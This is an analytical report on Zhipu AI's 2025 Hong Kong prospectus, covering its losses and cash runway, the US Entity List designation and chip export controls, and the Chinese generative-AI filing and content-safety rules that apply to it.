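# Risk and AI safety disclosures in Zhipu AI's Hong Kong prospectus of December 2025

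## What is the prospectus, and what losses does it disclose?

Zhipu AI is a Chinese developer of large language models. A group with roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in June 2019, and its models are called GLM. It also uses the brand Z.ai, and its registered name at the time of its share sale was Knowledge Atlas Technology. Most of its customers are businesses and public bodies, and it counted more than 8,000 of these institutional customers by mid-2025. Frost & Sullivan, which supplied market data for the share sale, ranked Zhipu second in China by 2024 revenue from large language models, with 6.6% of the market, and first among developers that are not part of a larger technology group.

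Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, after an offering at HK$116.20 each. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters, the offering raised over HK$4.3 billion (about US$560 million) and valued the company at about HK$51 billion. The underwriters then used an option to take more shares, which increased the gross proceeds to HK$5.0 billion.

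### The document and its versions

The prospectus, dated 30 December 2025, is the document through which Zhipu offered those shares to the public. Its accounts cover 2022, 2023, 2024 and the first half of 2025 (the "Track Record Period"). Most of its other statements are as of 22 December 2025 (the "Latest Practicable Date"). An earlier version, the post-hearing draft, appeared on the exchange's website the same month with the share price and every figure that depends on it blacked out. The final version has the same main accounts and adds the price, the expected proceeds and the company's estimate of how long its money would last. Hong Kong's stock exchange and securities regulator both disclaim responsibility for the contents, so the claims are Zhipu's own, though the historical figures come from an accountants' report.

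Zhipu could not have listed under the exchange's ordinary rules, which require a company to pass one of three financial tests. The first requires a record of profit. The other two don't, but they require revenue of at least HK$500 million in the latest year, and one also requires positive cash flow. Zhipu lost money in every period it reported, and its 2024 revenue was RMB312.4 million, or about HK$346 million at the exchange rate of January 2026. It instead used Chapter 18C, which the exchange introduced in 2023 for specialist technology companies that fail the ordinary tests. Under Chapter 18C, a company already selling its products needs only HK$250 million in revenue if its expected market value is high enough. Zhipu expected a value above HK$6 billion, which easily met this condition. Because Zhipu listed this way, the front pages of the prospectus carry a warning that shares in such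 companies are volatile, hard to value and liable to be overpriced.

### What the risk factors are for

A risk factor is a passage in a prospectus that warns investors of something that could harm the company. Investors get a list of what might go wrong. The company gets a record of having warned them, which helps if shareholders later complain that it misled them. The second use encourages long lists and conditional wording, and Zhipu's list is typical in both respects. It has seven groups of risks:

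- research and development
- commercialisation
- operations
- intellectual property
- financial condition and the need for more capital
- the places where the company does business
- the share offering itself

A typical entry describes an event and says it could have a "material adverse effect", meaning harm large enough to matter to an investor's decision. Zhipu states that it takes no view on how likely any of these events is, so readers cannot tell from the wording whether a given risk is remote or already occurring.

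The accounts are a better guide to the size of a problem than the risk factors. For example, the prospectus summary lists twelve major risks, including reliance on outside suppliers of computing power. Zhipu later reprinted all twelve in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and reworded only the one on Chinese regulation. In the same announcement, management described a shortage of computing power that had lasted since February 2026, but the risk factor on computing suppliers still treated disruption as a possibility.

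### Losses from 2022 to mid-2025

| RMB million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 190.9 |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 1,594.7 |
| Loss | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 | 2,357.9 |
| Part of the loss due to investors' redeemable instruments | 45.2 | 161.5 | 468.9 | 429.3 |
| Adjusted loss (company's measure) | 97.4 | 621.0 | 2,465.6 | 1,752.0 |
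| Net liabilities at end of period | 180.2 | 982.6 | 3,955.1 | 6,150.8 |
| Cash burn per month | 3.0 | 105.9 | 194.5 | 327.3 |

Between 2022 and 2024, Zhipu's revenue grew more than fivefold and its annual loss grew about twentyfold. Most of the difference came from spending on research and development, mainly computing fees. But the company would have lost money in the first half of 2025 even without that spending. Its gross profit, which is revenue less the direct cost of providing its services, was RMB95.4 million, while it spent RMB208.6 million on selling and marketing and RMB185.2 million on administration.

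The half-year figures make the business look worse than it was because of when Zhipu records revenue. It lost about RMB12 for every yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025, against RMB9.5 in 2024. But most of its revenue then came from models installed on customers' own machines, and it books that revenue only when the customer accepts delivery, which tends to happen late in the year. In 2024, only 14% of revenue came in the first six months. Over the whole of 2025, Zhipu lost about RMB6.5 per yuan of revenue, less than in 2024, although its total loss was much larger.

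Part of the loss involved no cash payment. Zhipu had raised more than RMB8,360 million in eight funding rounds before the listing, and the investors had the right to make the company buy back their shares. Accounting rules therefore treat those shares as a debt, recorded at the present value of what Zhipu would owe. That value rises over time, and Zhipu records each increase as a cost. These increases came to RMB429.3 million in the first half of 2025, or 18% of the loss.

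Zhipu's adjusted loss excludes this item, share-based pay (RMB158.9 million) and listing costs (RMB17.7 million). It comes to RMB1,752.0 million, about three-quarters of the reported loss. The adjusted figure is the better guide to how the business is doing from one period to the next, but it is the company's own measure, outside the accounting standards. Excluding share-based pay also favours the company, because paying staff in shares dilutes the other shareholders even though it costs no cash.

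The same buy-back rights account for the most alarming line in the table. At 30 June 2025 Zhipu's liabilities exceeded its assets by RMB6,150.8 million, and this figure, its net liabilities, had grown at every reporting date. The rights stood in the accounts at about RMB9,565 million (RMB6,676.9 million at the end of 2024, plus a rise of RMB2,887.8 million in the half-year). They were to end on listing, and the holdings would then count as ordinary equity. Taking them out of the liabilities turns the deficit into net assets of about RMB3,414 million:

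9,564.7 − 6,150.8 = 3,413.9

Zhipu had told investors to expect this reversal, which came on 8 January 2026, when the investors' instruments converted into equity. At the end of 2025, the company had net liabilities of RMB8,111.0 million, with the instruments counted as a liability of RMB10,072.8 million. Without that liability, it would have had net assets of about RMB1,962 million, before any money from the offering. The equivalent figure six months earlier was more than RMB1,400 million higher, and it fell because Zhipu was losing money on its operations. The conversion removed a claim on the company's money, but it brought in no cash and did not slow spending.

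### How long the money would last

At 31 October 2025 Zhipu had RMB8,943.1 million in cash, short-term investments and committed bank facilities, which are loans that banks have agreed to make when asked. The company divided this by its cash burn in the first half of the year:

8,943.1 ÷ 327.3 ≈ 27.3 months

The post-hearing draft leaves the answer blank. The final prospectus gives the same 27.3 months and two longer estimates. The estimate rises to 28.5 months with the 10% of net proceeds set aside for working capital, and to 38.9 months with all of the net proceeds, about RMB3,785 million.

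Zhipu defines burn more broadly than the term suggests, counting net cash used in operations, purchases of property and equipment, lease payments, and net purchases of wealth-management products, a kind of short-term investment. Operations alone used RMB1,327.2 million in the six months, or about RMB221 million a month, and at that rate the same funds would last about 40 months. Including investment purchases makes the company's estimate stricter than necessary, because Zhipu still owns that money and can count it again among the funds it divides by the burn rate.

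The figure for available funds is less cautious because so much of it is unused bank credit. At the end of 2025, Zhipu held RMB2,259.1 million in cash and RMB377.3 million in short-term investments, and had RMB5,235.9 million in unused bank facilities. Those facilities made up two-thirds of the total, and Zhipu would have to repay anything it borrowed from them. Its own cash and investments would have lasted about eight months at the spending rate in the prospectus.

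Zhipu's estimate also assumes a steady burn, with no significant rise in staff and no large capital spending, even though monthly burn had previously risen from RMB3.0 million to RMB327.3 million. The pace may already have quickened by year-end, when the three items together came to RMB7,872.3 million. That was RMB1,070.8 million less than two months earlier, a fall of about RMB535 million a month. The comparison is rough because the two documents may count bank facilities differently, and two months can include unusually large bills. On the other hand, the fall could understate Zhipu's costs because some of the year's bills were still unpaid. The amount it owed for computing services rose from RMB269.5 million to RMB727.3 million during 2025.

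### Results and fundraising after the listing

In the prospectus, Zhipu forecast a significant increase in its net loss for 2025, which it attributed to research spending and financial instruments issued to investors. As forecast, the audited loss rose, by 59.5% to RMB4,718.2 million, while revenue more than doubled to RMB724.3 million. The adjusted loss rose 29.1% to RMB3,182.0 million. About RMB1,003 million of the RMB1,760 million increase in the reported loss came from the investors' instruments and share-based pay, neither of which uses cash. Share-based pay, which the forecast in the prospectus summary had not mentioned, rose from RMB23.6 million to RMB558.3 million.

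The second half of 2025 was also steadier than the earlier trend suggested. Subtracting the first half from the full year leaves a loss of RMB2,360 million for July to December, almost the same as in January to June, and research spending was level too. The assumption of steady spending therefore held on the income statement for the six months after the prospectus accounts ended.

The prospectus's estimate of 38.9 months did not hold up in 2026. Zhipu had planned to put 70% of the net proceeds into research on general-purpose models and 10% each into its platform for delivering them, partnerships and strategic investments, and working capital. With the underwriters' extra shares, the net proceeds came to HK$4,896.2 million. By 30 June 2026, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), the company had used over 93% of that. This works out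 at roughly RMB700 million a month since the listing, more than twice the burn rate in the prospectus. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the proceeds could also go into investments and Zhipu may have spent them first instead of drawing on its bank facilities. Even so, investors who read the estimate had little reason to expect the company to use nearly all of the new money in less than six months.

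Zhipu announced the placing on 9 July 2026. It appointed an agent to sell up to 19.78 million new shares to professional and institutional investors at HK$1,588 each, nearly fourteen times the offer price six months earlier. A full sale would raise about HK$31.4 billion after costs, more than six times the net proceeds of the listing, through new shares equal to only 4.4% of those already in issue. Zhipu expected to spend all of the money by the end of 2027 on research and computing, expansion and acquisitions, and working capital. That implies spending of around RMB1,600 million a month, about five times the rate in the prospectus. The disclosed risk that Zhipu would need more capital had materialised within half a year, though in a mild form, because the share price had made capital very cheap to raise.

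On 31 August 2026 the company, by then renamed Z.AI Co., Ltd., published its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The business magazine Caixin reported in *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) that the headline loss was RMB2,072 million, 12.1% less than a year earlier, and that revenue had risen fivefold to RMB954 million. The loss fell because the first half of 2025 included an accounting charge of RMB429.3 million for the investors' instruments, which no longer existed after 8 January 2026. Without that charge, the earlier loss would have been about RMB1,929 million, which is smaller than the new one.

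Zhipu's adjusted loss rose from RMB1.752 billion to RMB1.964 billion, according to *智谱：上半年收入9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026), a report by the financial news service Yicai. Its loss from operations also rose, from RMB1.90 billion to RMB2.15 billion, according to *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. So the prospectus's warning of larger losses still applied eight months later, even though the reported loss had begun to fall.

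In the prospectus, Zhipu planned to reach profit by growing revenue until it covered costs. Huxiu calculates that the adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell from RMB9.2 to RMB2.1 in a year. Almost all of the revenue growth came from customers who pay to use the models over the internet, and the gross margin on that business rose from slightly negative to 24.6%. But the gap between costs and revenue was still widening in absolute terms, as gross profit rose by about RMB160 million while research spending rose by about RMB540 million.

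Growth accelerated again after June. Management said August revenue from the online platform, multiplied by twelve, was US$1.6 billion. That is about RMB900 million for the month, nearly as much as the company's revenue in the whole first half. At a gross margin of 24.6%, it would produce about RMB220 million in gross profit. Research and development cost about RMB355 million a month in the first half of 2026, so even at August's pace Zhipu would need a higher margin or much more revenue to cover this cost.

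## How does Zhipu describe the US Entity List designation and its access to chips?

Zhipu spends most of its research budget on computing power. Since January 2025, US export rules have barred it from buying American chips without a licence, which it is unlikely to get. In the prospectus, the company argues that this has done it no material harm. That is reasonable for the period the argument covers, because Zhipu had already stopped buying such chips and was renting computing power instead. But Zhipu does not identify the chips it rents, and its forecast assumes that US rules will not get stricter, although they did in November 2026.

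### The listing and the US government's reason

On 16 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List. Organisations on this list may not receive items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without a licence. The notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives only one reason for the listing, which is that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research.

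A committee of officials from several US departments, including Defense and State, makes these decisions by majority vote. It must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The notice does not give those facts for Zhipu or name any military customer or project.

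Zhipu strongly opposed the decision and said the accusations had no factual basis, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Takes First Step Toward IPO With Pre-Listing Tutoring*. It also expected no substantial effect on its business. Outsiders cannot tell who is right from a bare accusation and a general denial. Investors could easily have missed the dispute, because the risk factor on export controls gives the date and legal effect of the Entity List designation but omits the military allegation.

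### What the restriction covers

The EAR reach well beyond goods made in the United States. As Zhipu explains in the prospectus, they cover:

- goods, software and technology of US origin
- foreign-made items with more than a minimum share of controlled US content
- foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain US software or technology

A chip made in Asia can therefore fall under US rules because of the tools used to make it. For the ten listed companies, the licence requirement applies to everything subject to the EAR, even ordinary items, and BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial". Suppliers can still sell them items outside the EAR, which can include Chinese chips with little or no US technology.

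The commentary site Geopolitechs reported that Zhipu had also received a "Footnote 4" designation, which brings more foreign-made products under the rules. The Federal Register entries have no such footnote, so the report appears to be mistaken.

When Zhipu was listed, US export controls already applied to all of China. Since October 2022, BIS has progressively tightened limits on the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company that already had trouble buying the best American chips loses less by being listed. Zhipu's argument concerns only this additional loss, so it could be right about the listing even if export controls as a whole have harmed it a great deal.

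### Zhipu's argument that the harm is not material

Zhipu makes its case in five steps:

1. Before the listing, it lawfully bought some computing hardware containing US-origin AI chips, but it has bought nothing subject to the EAR since August 2023.
2. It "did not rely on any specific EAR items" between 2022 and mid-2025.
3. It has bought no AI chips of any kind since the listing, and it had no plans for its own AI data centre.
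4. It rents computing power from cloud providers in China, whose services were not subject to the EAR as of 22 December 2025.
5. The restrictions do not automatically apply to companies in its group that are not on the list.

The directors conclude that the Entity List designation has had no material adverse impact and will have none in the near future, "assuming there is no expansion of the EAR restrictions" or of the designation itself. They add that no material investor, customer or supplier had left because of it.

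The August 2023 date is the best evidence for this conclusion. Zhipu's purchases of US-origin items ended about 17 months before the Entity List designation, so the designation cannot have interrupted them. But the claim to have bought no US-origin items since then is broad. Taken literally, it would cover American laptops and office software, which a company with 883 employees would have gone more than two years without buying. Zhipu may have meant only computing hardware.

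The earlier purchases are harder to reconcile with Zhipu's claim that it did not rely on EAR items. The claim's meaning may depend on the word "specific". The claim is plausible if it means that Zhipu could have replaced any single product, since its models were compatible with more than 40 chip platforms by mid-2025, though compatibility does not show that it could train a leading model on each of them. If it means that US chips were unimportant to Zhipu's work, it is doubtful for 2022 and much of 2023, when Zhipu was still buying them and rented much less computing power than it did later.

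The accounts are consistent with Zhipu's statement that it has stopped buying chips. Capital expenditure fell from RMB462.3 million in 2024 to RMB74.7 million in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's annual results. The company says none of the 2024 spending went on items subject to the US Export Administration Regulations. Zhipu infers that losing access to US chips did no harm because it had no plans for a data centre. That is fair for 2025, but the Entity List designation also makes it much harder to build a data centre with American chips if Zhipu's plans change.

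Zhipu's most important claim, about cloud services, is also the one it explains least. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents time on a chip does not receive the chip. A Chinese cloud company could therefore run American processors and still sell a service outside the EAR. Zhipu describes the legal status of the services but does not identify the chips, either in its account of the listing or in its risk factor on computing suppliers, so readers cannot tell whether it has moved away from American hardware or now uses it through another company.

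Renting computing power protects Zhipu from the direct legal effect of the Entity List designation, but not from a shortage of chips. A provider with American chips may struggle to replace or add to them, while one with Chinese chips depends on how many China can make. In the risk factor on computing, Zhipu acknowledges that its suppliers rely on "highly specialized and regulated global supply chains" and that export controls could affect their prices and services.

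### Companies in the group that are not on the list

Zhipu bases its claim about companies not on the Entity List on advice from its sanctions lawyers. They quote guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security that the restrictions do not in themselves apply to legally separate affiliates. Suppliers may sell such an affiliate items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, provided that no listed company is the buyer or end user or otherwise receives the items, and that the affiliate is not acting as a front. Zhipu therefore could not lawfully use an unlisted subsidiary to buy chips for its listed parent, which limits how much the guidance helps the group.

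BIS had already written a rule to remove most of this separation. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed ones, as Skadden, another law firm, explains in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS suspended the rule for one year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The lawyers' advice was therefore correct at the date of the prospectus, but it depended on a temporary suspension that the passage does not mention.

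The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension, which was due to end in November 2026, by two months to 10 January 2027. If BIS then lets the rule take effect, the rule will cover every foreign subsidiary that Zhipu owns at least half of, because the parent company is on the Entity List. The immediate effect on Zhipu's chip supply would be small if it still buys no chips, but those subsidiaries would also need licences for American software and equipment.

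### Dependence on rented computing

Zhipu discusses its computing suppliers in a separate risk factor, and the figures there show how much the company depends on them.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing service fees (RMB million) | 14.6 | 311.7 | 1,552.8 | 1,145.1 |
| Share of research and development spending | 17.3% | 58.9% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Fees per yuan of revenue (RMB) | 0.25 | 2.50 | 4.97 | 6.00 |

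In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent six times its revenue on computing for research. That ratio is somewhat inflated because Zhipu earns most of its revenue late in the year. Still, a 10% rise in computing prices would have added about RMB115 million to its costs in that period, more than its entire gross profit.

Zhipu warns of shortages, price rises and changes in suppliers' terms, including the loss of access to core technologies. It says it might not find a replacement in time, or might have to pay a premium for one. It does not estimate how much US controls already add to its costs, but they probably add something because they limit the supply of advanced chips to the companies it rents from.

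The computing shortage of February 2026 came soon after the share sale. In its annual results, Knowledge Atlas Technology described "computing power panic" in the market as demand surged. Management attributed the surge to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and use far more computing than chatbots. The company did not blame export controls in that account, though controls can make it harder for suppliers to meet rising demand.

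The shortage also benefited Zhipu by letting it charge more. In February 2026, it raised the price of its subscription for programmers by 30% and ended discounts for new customers. By March, its prices for developers using its models through its online platform were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. The prospectus had presented a computing shortage only as a threat, but Zhipu passed at least part of the cost on to customers. However, a company short of computing power also has to turn business away.

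Zhipu's other response was to use more Chinese chips. Management said it was adapting its models to them from the day of release and rewriting low-level software to suit them. It claimed that GLM models now ran about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on leading international ones. Even if this is right, it concerns only inference, which means running a finished model for users. The claim does not cover training new models, which is often more demanding, or how many Chinese chips Zhipu can get.

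Zhipu continued to rely on rented computing after its listing. When it announced a sale of new shares in July 2026, it planned to spend part of the proceeds on buying or leasing cloud services and repaying related loans. The proceeds could help Zhipu pay high prices, but they could not remove a legal limit on what suppliers may offer.

### The new US rule on remote access

The directors assumed in their conclusion that US restrictions would not expand, but the risk factors describe how they could. Zhipu warned that the US government might restrict cloud computing for Chinese companies that train AI. It mentioned the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close gaps that allow access to American technology through the cloud. A member of Congress had reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and it had unanimous support in the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The directors' assumption therefore excluded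 one of the most likely ways for export controls to hurt the company.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed, of 12 million. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a leading developer needs to train a large model. The rule counts data centres that operate as one network together, and it also applies if the owner of the chips later starts serving Chinese customers. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

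How much the new rule affects Zhipu depends on facts missing from the prospectus. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as data centres in third countries, whereas Zhipu rents from providers in China. If those providers use Chinese chips in China, the direct effect should be small. But Chinese cloud companies can also run data centres abroad, and the new control applies to the chips wherever they are. In March 2026, Zhipu's management also said it was exploring partnerships with overseas computing platforms. A large platform with advanced American chips could now need a licence to serve Zhipu.

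The rule may raise Zhipu's costs indirectly even if all of its computing is in China, because other Chinese developers that lose access to data centres abroad will look for capacity at home, which could push up prices. It is too soon to tell whether this is happening. But the rule has already made the assumption behind the directors' forecast out of date, less than eleven months after the date of the prospectus.

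### Compliance and the route off the list

Zhipu responded to the listing with a group-wide export compliance programme that follows BIS's guidance on effective programmes. The legal department oversees compliance. A committee of the general manager and staff from the legal, finance, information systems and procurement departments answers employees' questions about export controls and investigates possible violations. Zhipu checks whether the products it buys and makes are subject to the EAR, and screens customers and suppliers against sanctions lists from the US, the UK, the EU, the United Nations and Australia. It bars group companies that are not on the Entity List from supplying items subject to the EAR to those that are. The programme also includes staff training, internal audits and a channel for reporting violations.

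Zhipu's lawyers judged the controls reasonably adequate and effective, provided the company carries them out. Zhipu describes several of them as measures it will take, and in the risk factors it gives no assurance that the controls will be sufficient or that staff will follow them strictly. The prospectus describes a detailed policy but offers little evidence of how well it works.

Zhipu wants to be removed from the Entity List and sees a record of compliance as preparation for a request, which it had not made by 22 December 2025. Removal is harder than listing because the US committee must vote unanimously to remove a company but needs only a majority to add one. Careful purchasing helps Zhipu show that it obeys the export rules, but BIS listed the company for allegedly contributing to China's military modernisation, and a successful request would probably have to answer that allegation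 too.

### Limits on American investors

The Entity List designation also kept American investors out of the share offering, an effect that the directors' argument about chips does not address. A US rule in force since January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on certain technologies. According to Zhipu's lawyers, its activities would normally have required American investors only to notify the US government. Because Zhipu was on the Entity List, the rule instead prohibited Americans from buying its shares before they traded publicly, with limited exceptions. Zhipu therefore sold the shares outside the United States to non-American investors, and warned that the absence of American investors could lower the share price and make the shares harder to trade.

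The investment ban had an exception for publicly traded securities, so Americans could buy the shares once they were listed. By July 2026, Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) was offering new shares to large institutional investors in the United States as well as to buyers elsewhere. The investment ban was therefore much less of an obstacle than the prospectus had warned it might be, while the restrictions on computing became tighter.

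## Which Chinese AI and content rules does the prospectus say apply?

In China, Zhipu must follow rules on how it launches AI services, what its models generate and how it handles users' data. It names three sets of rules in the prospectus's risk factor on AI regulation, and adds labelling requirements and many data laws in a later chapter. Zhipu reports that it has made the required filings and has not been penalised under the AI rules, and its directors expect no material harm from them. But the passages on data protection omit a public finding from May 2025 that a Zhipu app had collected more personal data than users authorised.

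### The three sets of rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and generative AI, issued all three sets of rules jointly with other ministries. The rules overlap, so a single chatbot can fall under all three sets.

| Rules | In force since | Who they cover | Around launch | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Services that use algorithms to select, rank or generate information for users | Algorithm filing and security assessment* | An option to turn off personalised recommendations; no unreasonable price differences based on users' habits; a mode for minors |
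| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Online services that generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and companies that supply the technology | Algorithm filing*; security assessment of new products and functions* | Identity checks on users; a database for spotting illegal content; labels |
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Algorithm filing and security assessment*; lawful training data | Responsibility for content; protection of users' data; action against users who break the law |

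The asterisks mark duties that apply only to services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization". Broadly, these services can spread views or help people organise, and in practice they include public chatbots.

The algorithm provisions began with feeds and search results, but they also cover algorithms that generate content, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The deep synthesis provisions (Cyberspace Administration of China, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) apply to any online information service in mainland China that uses the technology. The Interim Measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) exempt companies and institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

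Zhipu accepts that its cloud products come under the deep synthesis provisions. It also treats its models and agents as generative AI services under the Interim Measures, without distinguishing those it offers to the public from those it installs for a customer's private use.

### Assessment, filing and registration

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires both a security assessment and an algorithm filing, as 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, explain. Companies also have to file the generative AI service itself or, in some cases, register it. These steps are easy to confuse:

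- In a security assessment, the provider examines the service for risks such as illegal output.
- In an algorithm filing, the provider tells the CAC what an algorithm does and how it works, and submits its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. The deadline is ten working days after the service starts.
- In a generative AI filing, the provider applies to the provincial office of the CAC before launch. That office passes the application up to the national CAC, which publishes a number for each service that gets through.
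- Registration is for services that directly call a model someone else has already filed, for example over the internet. Local CAC offices handle it.

In *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, the law firm Zhong Lun describes algorithm filing as a way to enforce transparency. This filing is due after launch, so it does not delay a new service, but the generative AI filing can. The distinction between filing and registering a service comes from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. By 1 November 2025, China had 611 filed services and 306 registered applications, according to GMT8 Press's *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025).

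Zhipu reports 14 algorithm filings between June 2023 and November 2025, and eight generative AI filings between August 2023 and June 2025. The start of the second period is consistent with the launch of its chatbot, Qingyan, on 31 August 2023, according to TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI launches generative AI assistant Zhipu Qingyan* (2023). Zhipu does not list the products or filing numbers with these totals, so an investor would have to search the CAC's public lists to learn which services the eight filings cover. Users should find filing details more easily, because under a Beijing notice relayed by Zhitong Finance (2025), apps already on the market are to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

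### The claim that no approval was required

In the summary of the post-hearing draft, Zhipu says that "no regulatory approval had been required" for its products as of 22 December 2025, as part of its argument that its models and agents qualify for a Chapter 18C listing. Read narrowly, the statement is consistent with the filing duties. The Interim Measures use the word for a filing, not a licence, and the duty applies to public services, whereas Zhipu's statement is about the underlying products.

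In practice, a generative AI filing works much like an approval, because officials review the application and only successful services receive a number. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* also treats the September 2023 list as authorisation to offer chatbots to the public. A reader who relied on Zhipu's statement alone would underestimate the state's control over when a chatbot reaches the market.

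Zhipu also needs licences to run its online business. The company and a subsidiary, Beijing Knowledge Huixing, each hold a telecommunications licence for internet information services, with expiry dates in April 2029 and January 2030. Before Zhipu opens a service to the public, its legal department checks which approvals and filings the service needs and prepares the documents.

Failure to comply can have immediate consequences. 解 and 赵 report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The store told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

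### What it means to be a content producer

Under the Interim Measures, a provider bears the responsibility of a producer of online content. In effect, if a chatbot invents a defamatory story about a real person, the company behind it cannot put all the blame on the user who asked for it. The company must stop generating the illegal content, stop its spread, remove it, fix the problem (for example by retraining the model) and report the matter to the authorities. If users break the law through the service, the company must warn them, restrict their use or cut them off, depending on the case. It must also keep records and report those users.

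Zhipu says that to meet these duties it keeps a database of sensitive words, runs automated checks on content and uses its own models to judge words in context. Staff then recheck a sample of the high-risk content that the automated system has screened. Users can also file complaints. The description is plausible, but it includes no figures on how much illegal content the system catches or misses. Because staff see only a sample, the result depends mainly on the automated checks.

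### How the national standard tests a model

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what a safety assessment should involve. It took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The "T" in the number marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory, but its purposes include supporting the filing and registration of services.

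The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern political and social content, including incitement to subvert state power, separatism and pornography, and nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not include dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, which Zhipu's voluntary safety commitments come closer to addressing.

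To prepare, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types and updates it monthly. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The main tests are:

| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
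| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Suppose a model gives risky answers to 80 of 1,000 questions. It scores 92% and passes that test. It also passes the next test if it refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96.7%). But if it refuses 20 of the 300 questions it should answer (6.7%), it fails the assessment. The questions it should answer include questions about China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, so a general-purpose model cannot pass by refusing every question that sounds political.

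The 90% threshold is an average over all the risk types, so a model can pass even if it gets every question on one type wrong. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each type of political or discriminatory content, which is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000, or about 25 questions in a random sample of 1,000. A model that got all 25 wrong but made no other mistakes would still score 97.5%, though officials would probably notice the pattern.

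The test also applies to the model's answers before any filter removes or changes them, so Zhipu's database of sensitive words would not improve the score, though it may make the company's public services safer. Zhipu does not give its scores in its account of the AI rules. All eight of its generative AI filings came before the standard took effect, so they are not evidence that its models meet the standard.

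After launch, providers must monitor what users enter, employ enough people to oversee the service and reassess the model after important updates. CSET's translators question how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

### Zhipu's record of compliance

Zhipu's directors conclude that the company has not broken the AI rules in any material respect, and its Chinese lawyers agree. The directors cite Zhipu's completed filings and the absence of penalties, material inquiries or warnings under those rules up to 22 December 2025. This is evidence that Zhipu dealt with the regulator properly, but weaker evidence that its services complied day to day, because a regulator can miss a violation or choose not to pursue it.

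Zhipu is more cautious in the risk factor, where it warns that authorities may issue new rules or interpret existing ones differently, and that it cannot promise its measures will be "always considered sufficient". This is compatible with the directors' statement about the company's record, because the risk factor also covers the future.

Zhipu's record on data protection is harder to assess. Its apps collect phone numbers, device identifiers and whatever users type or upload. The company says its use of this data "does not exceed the scope authorized by users". But in May 2025, a testing centre affiliated with China's public security authorities listed a Zhipu app among 35 that illegally collected and used personal data. The centre found that the app gathered more data than users had authorised, according to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Kimi, Zhipu among 35 apps cited for data-protection violations*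 (2025). The app was probably Qingyan, Zhipu's main consumer chatbot.

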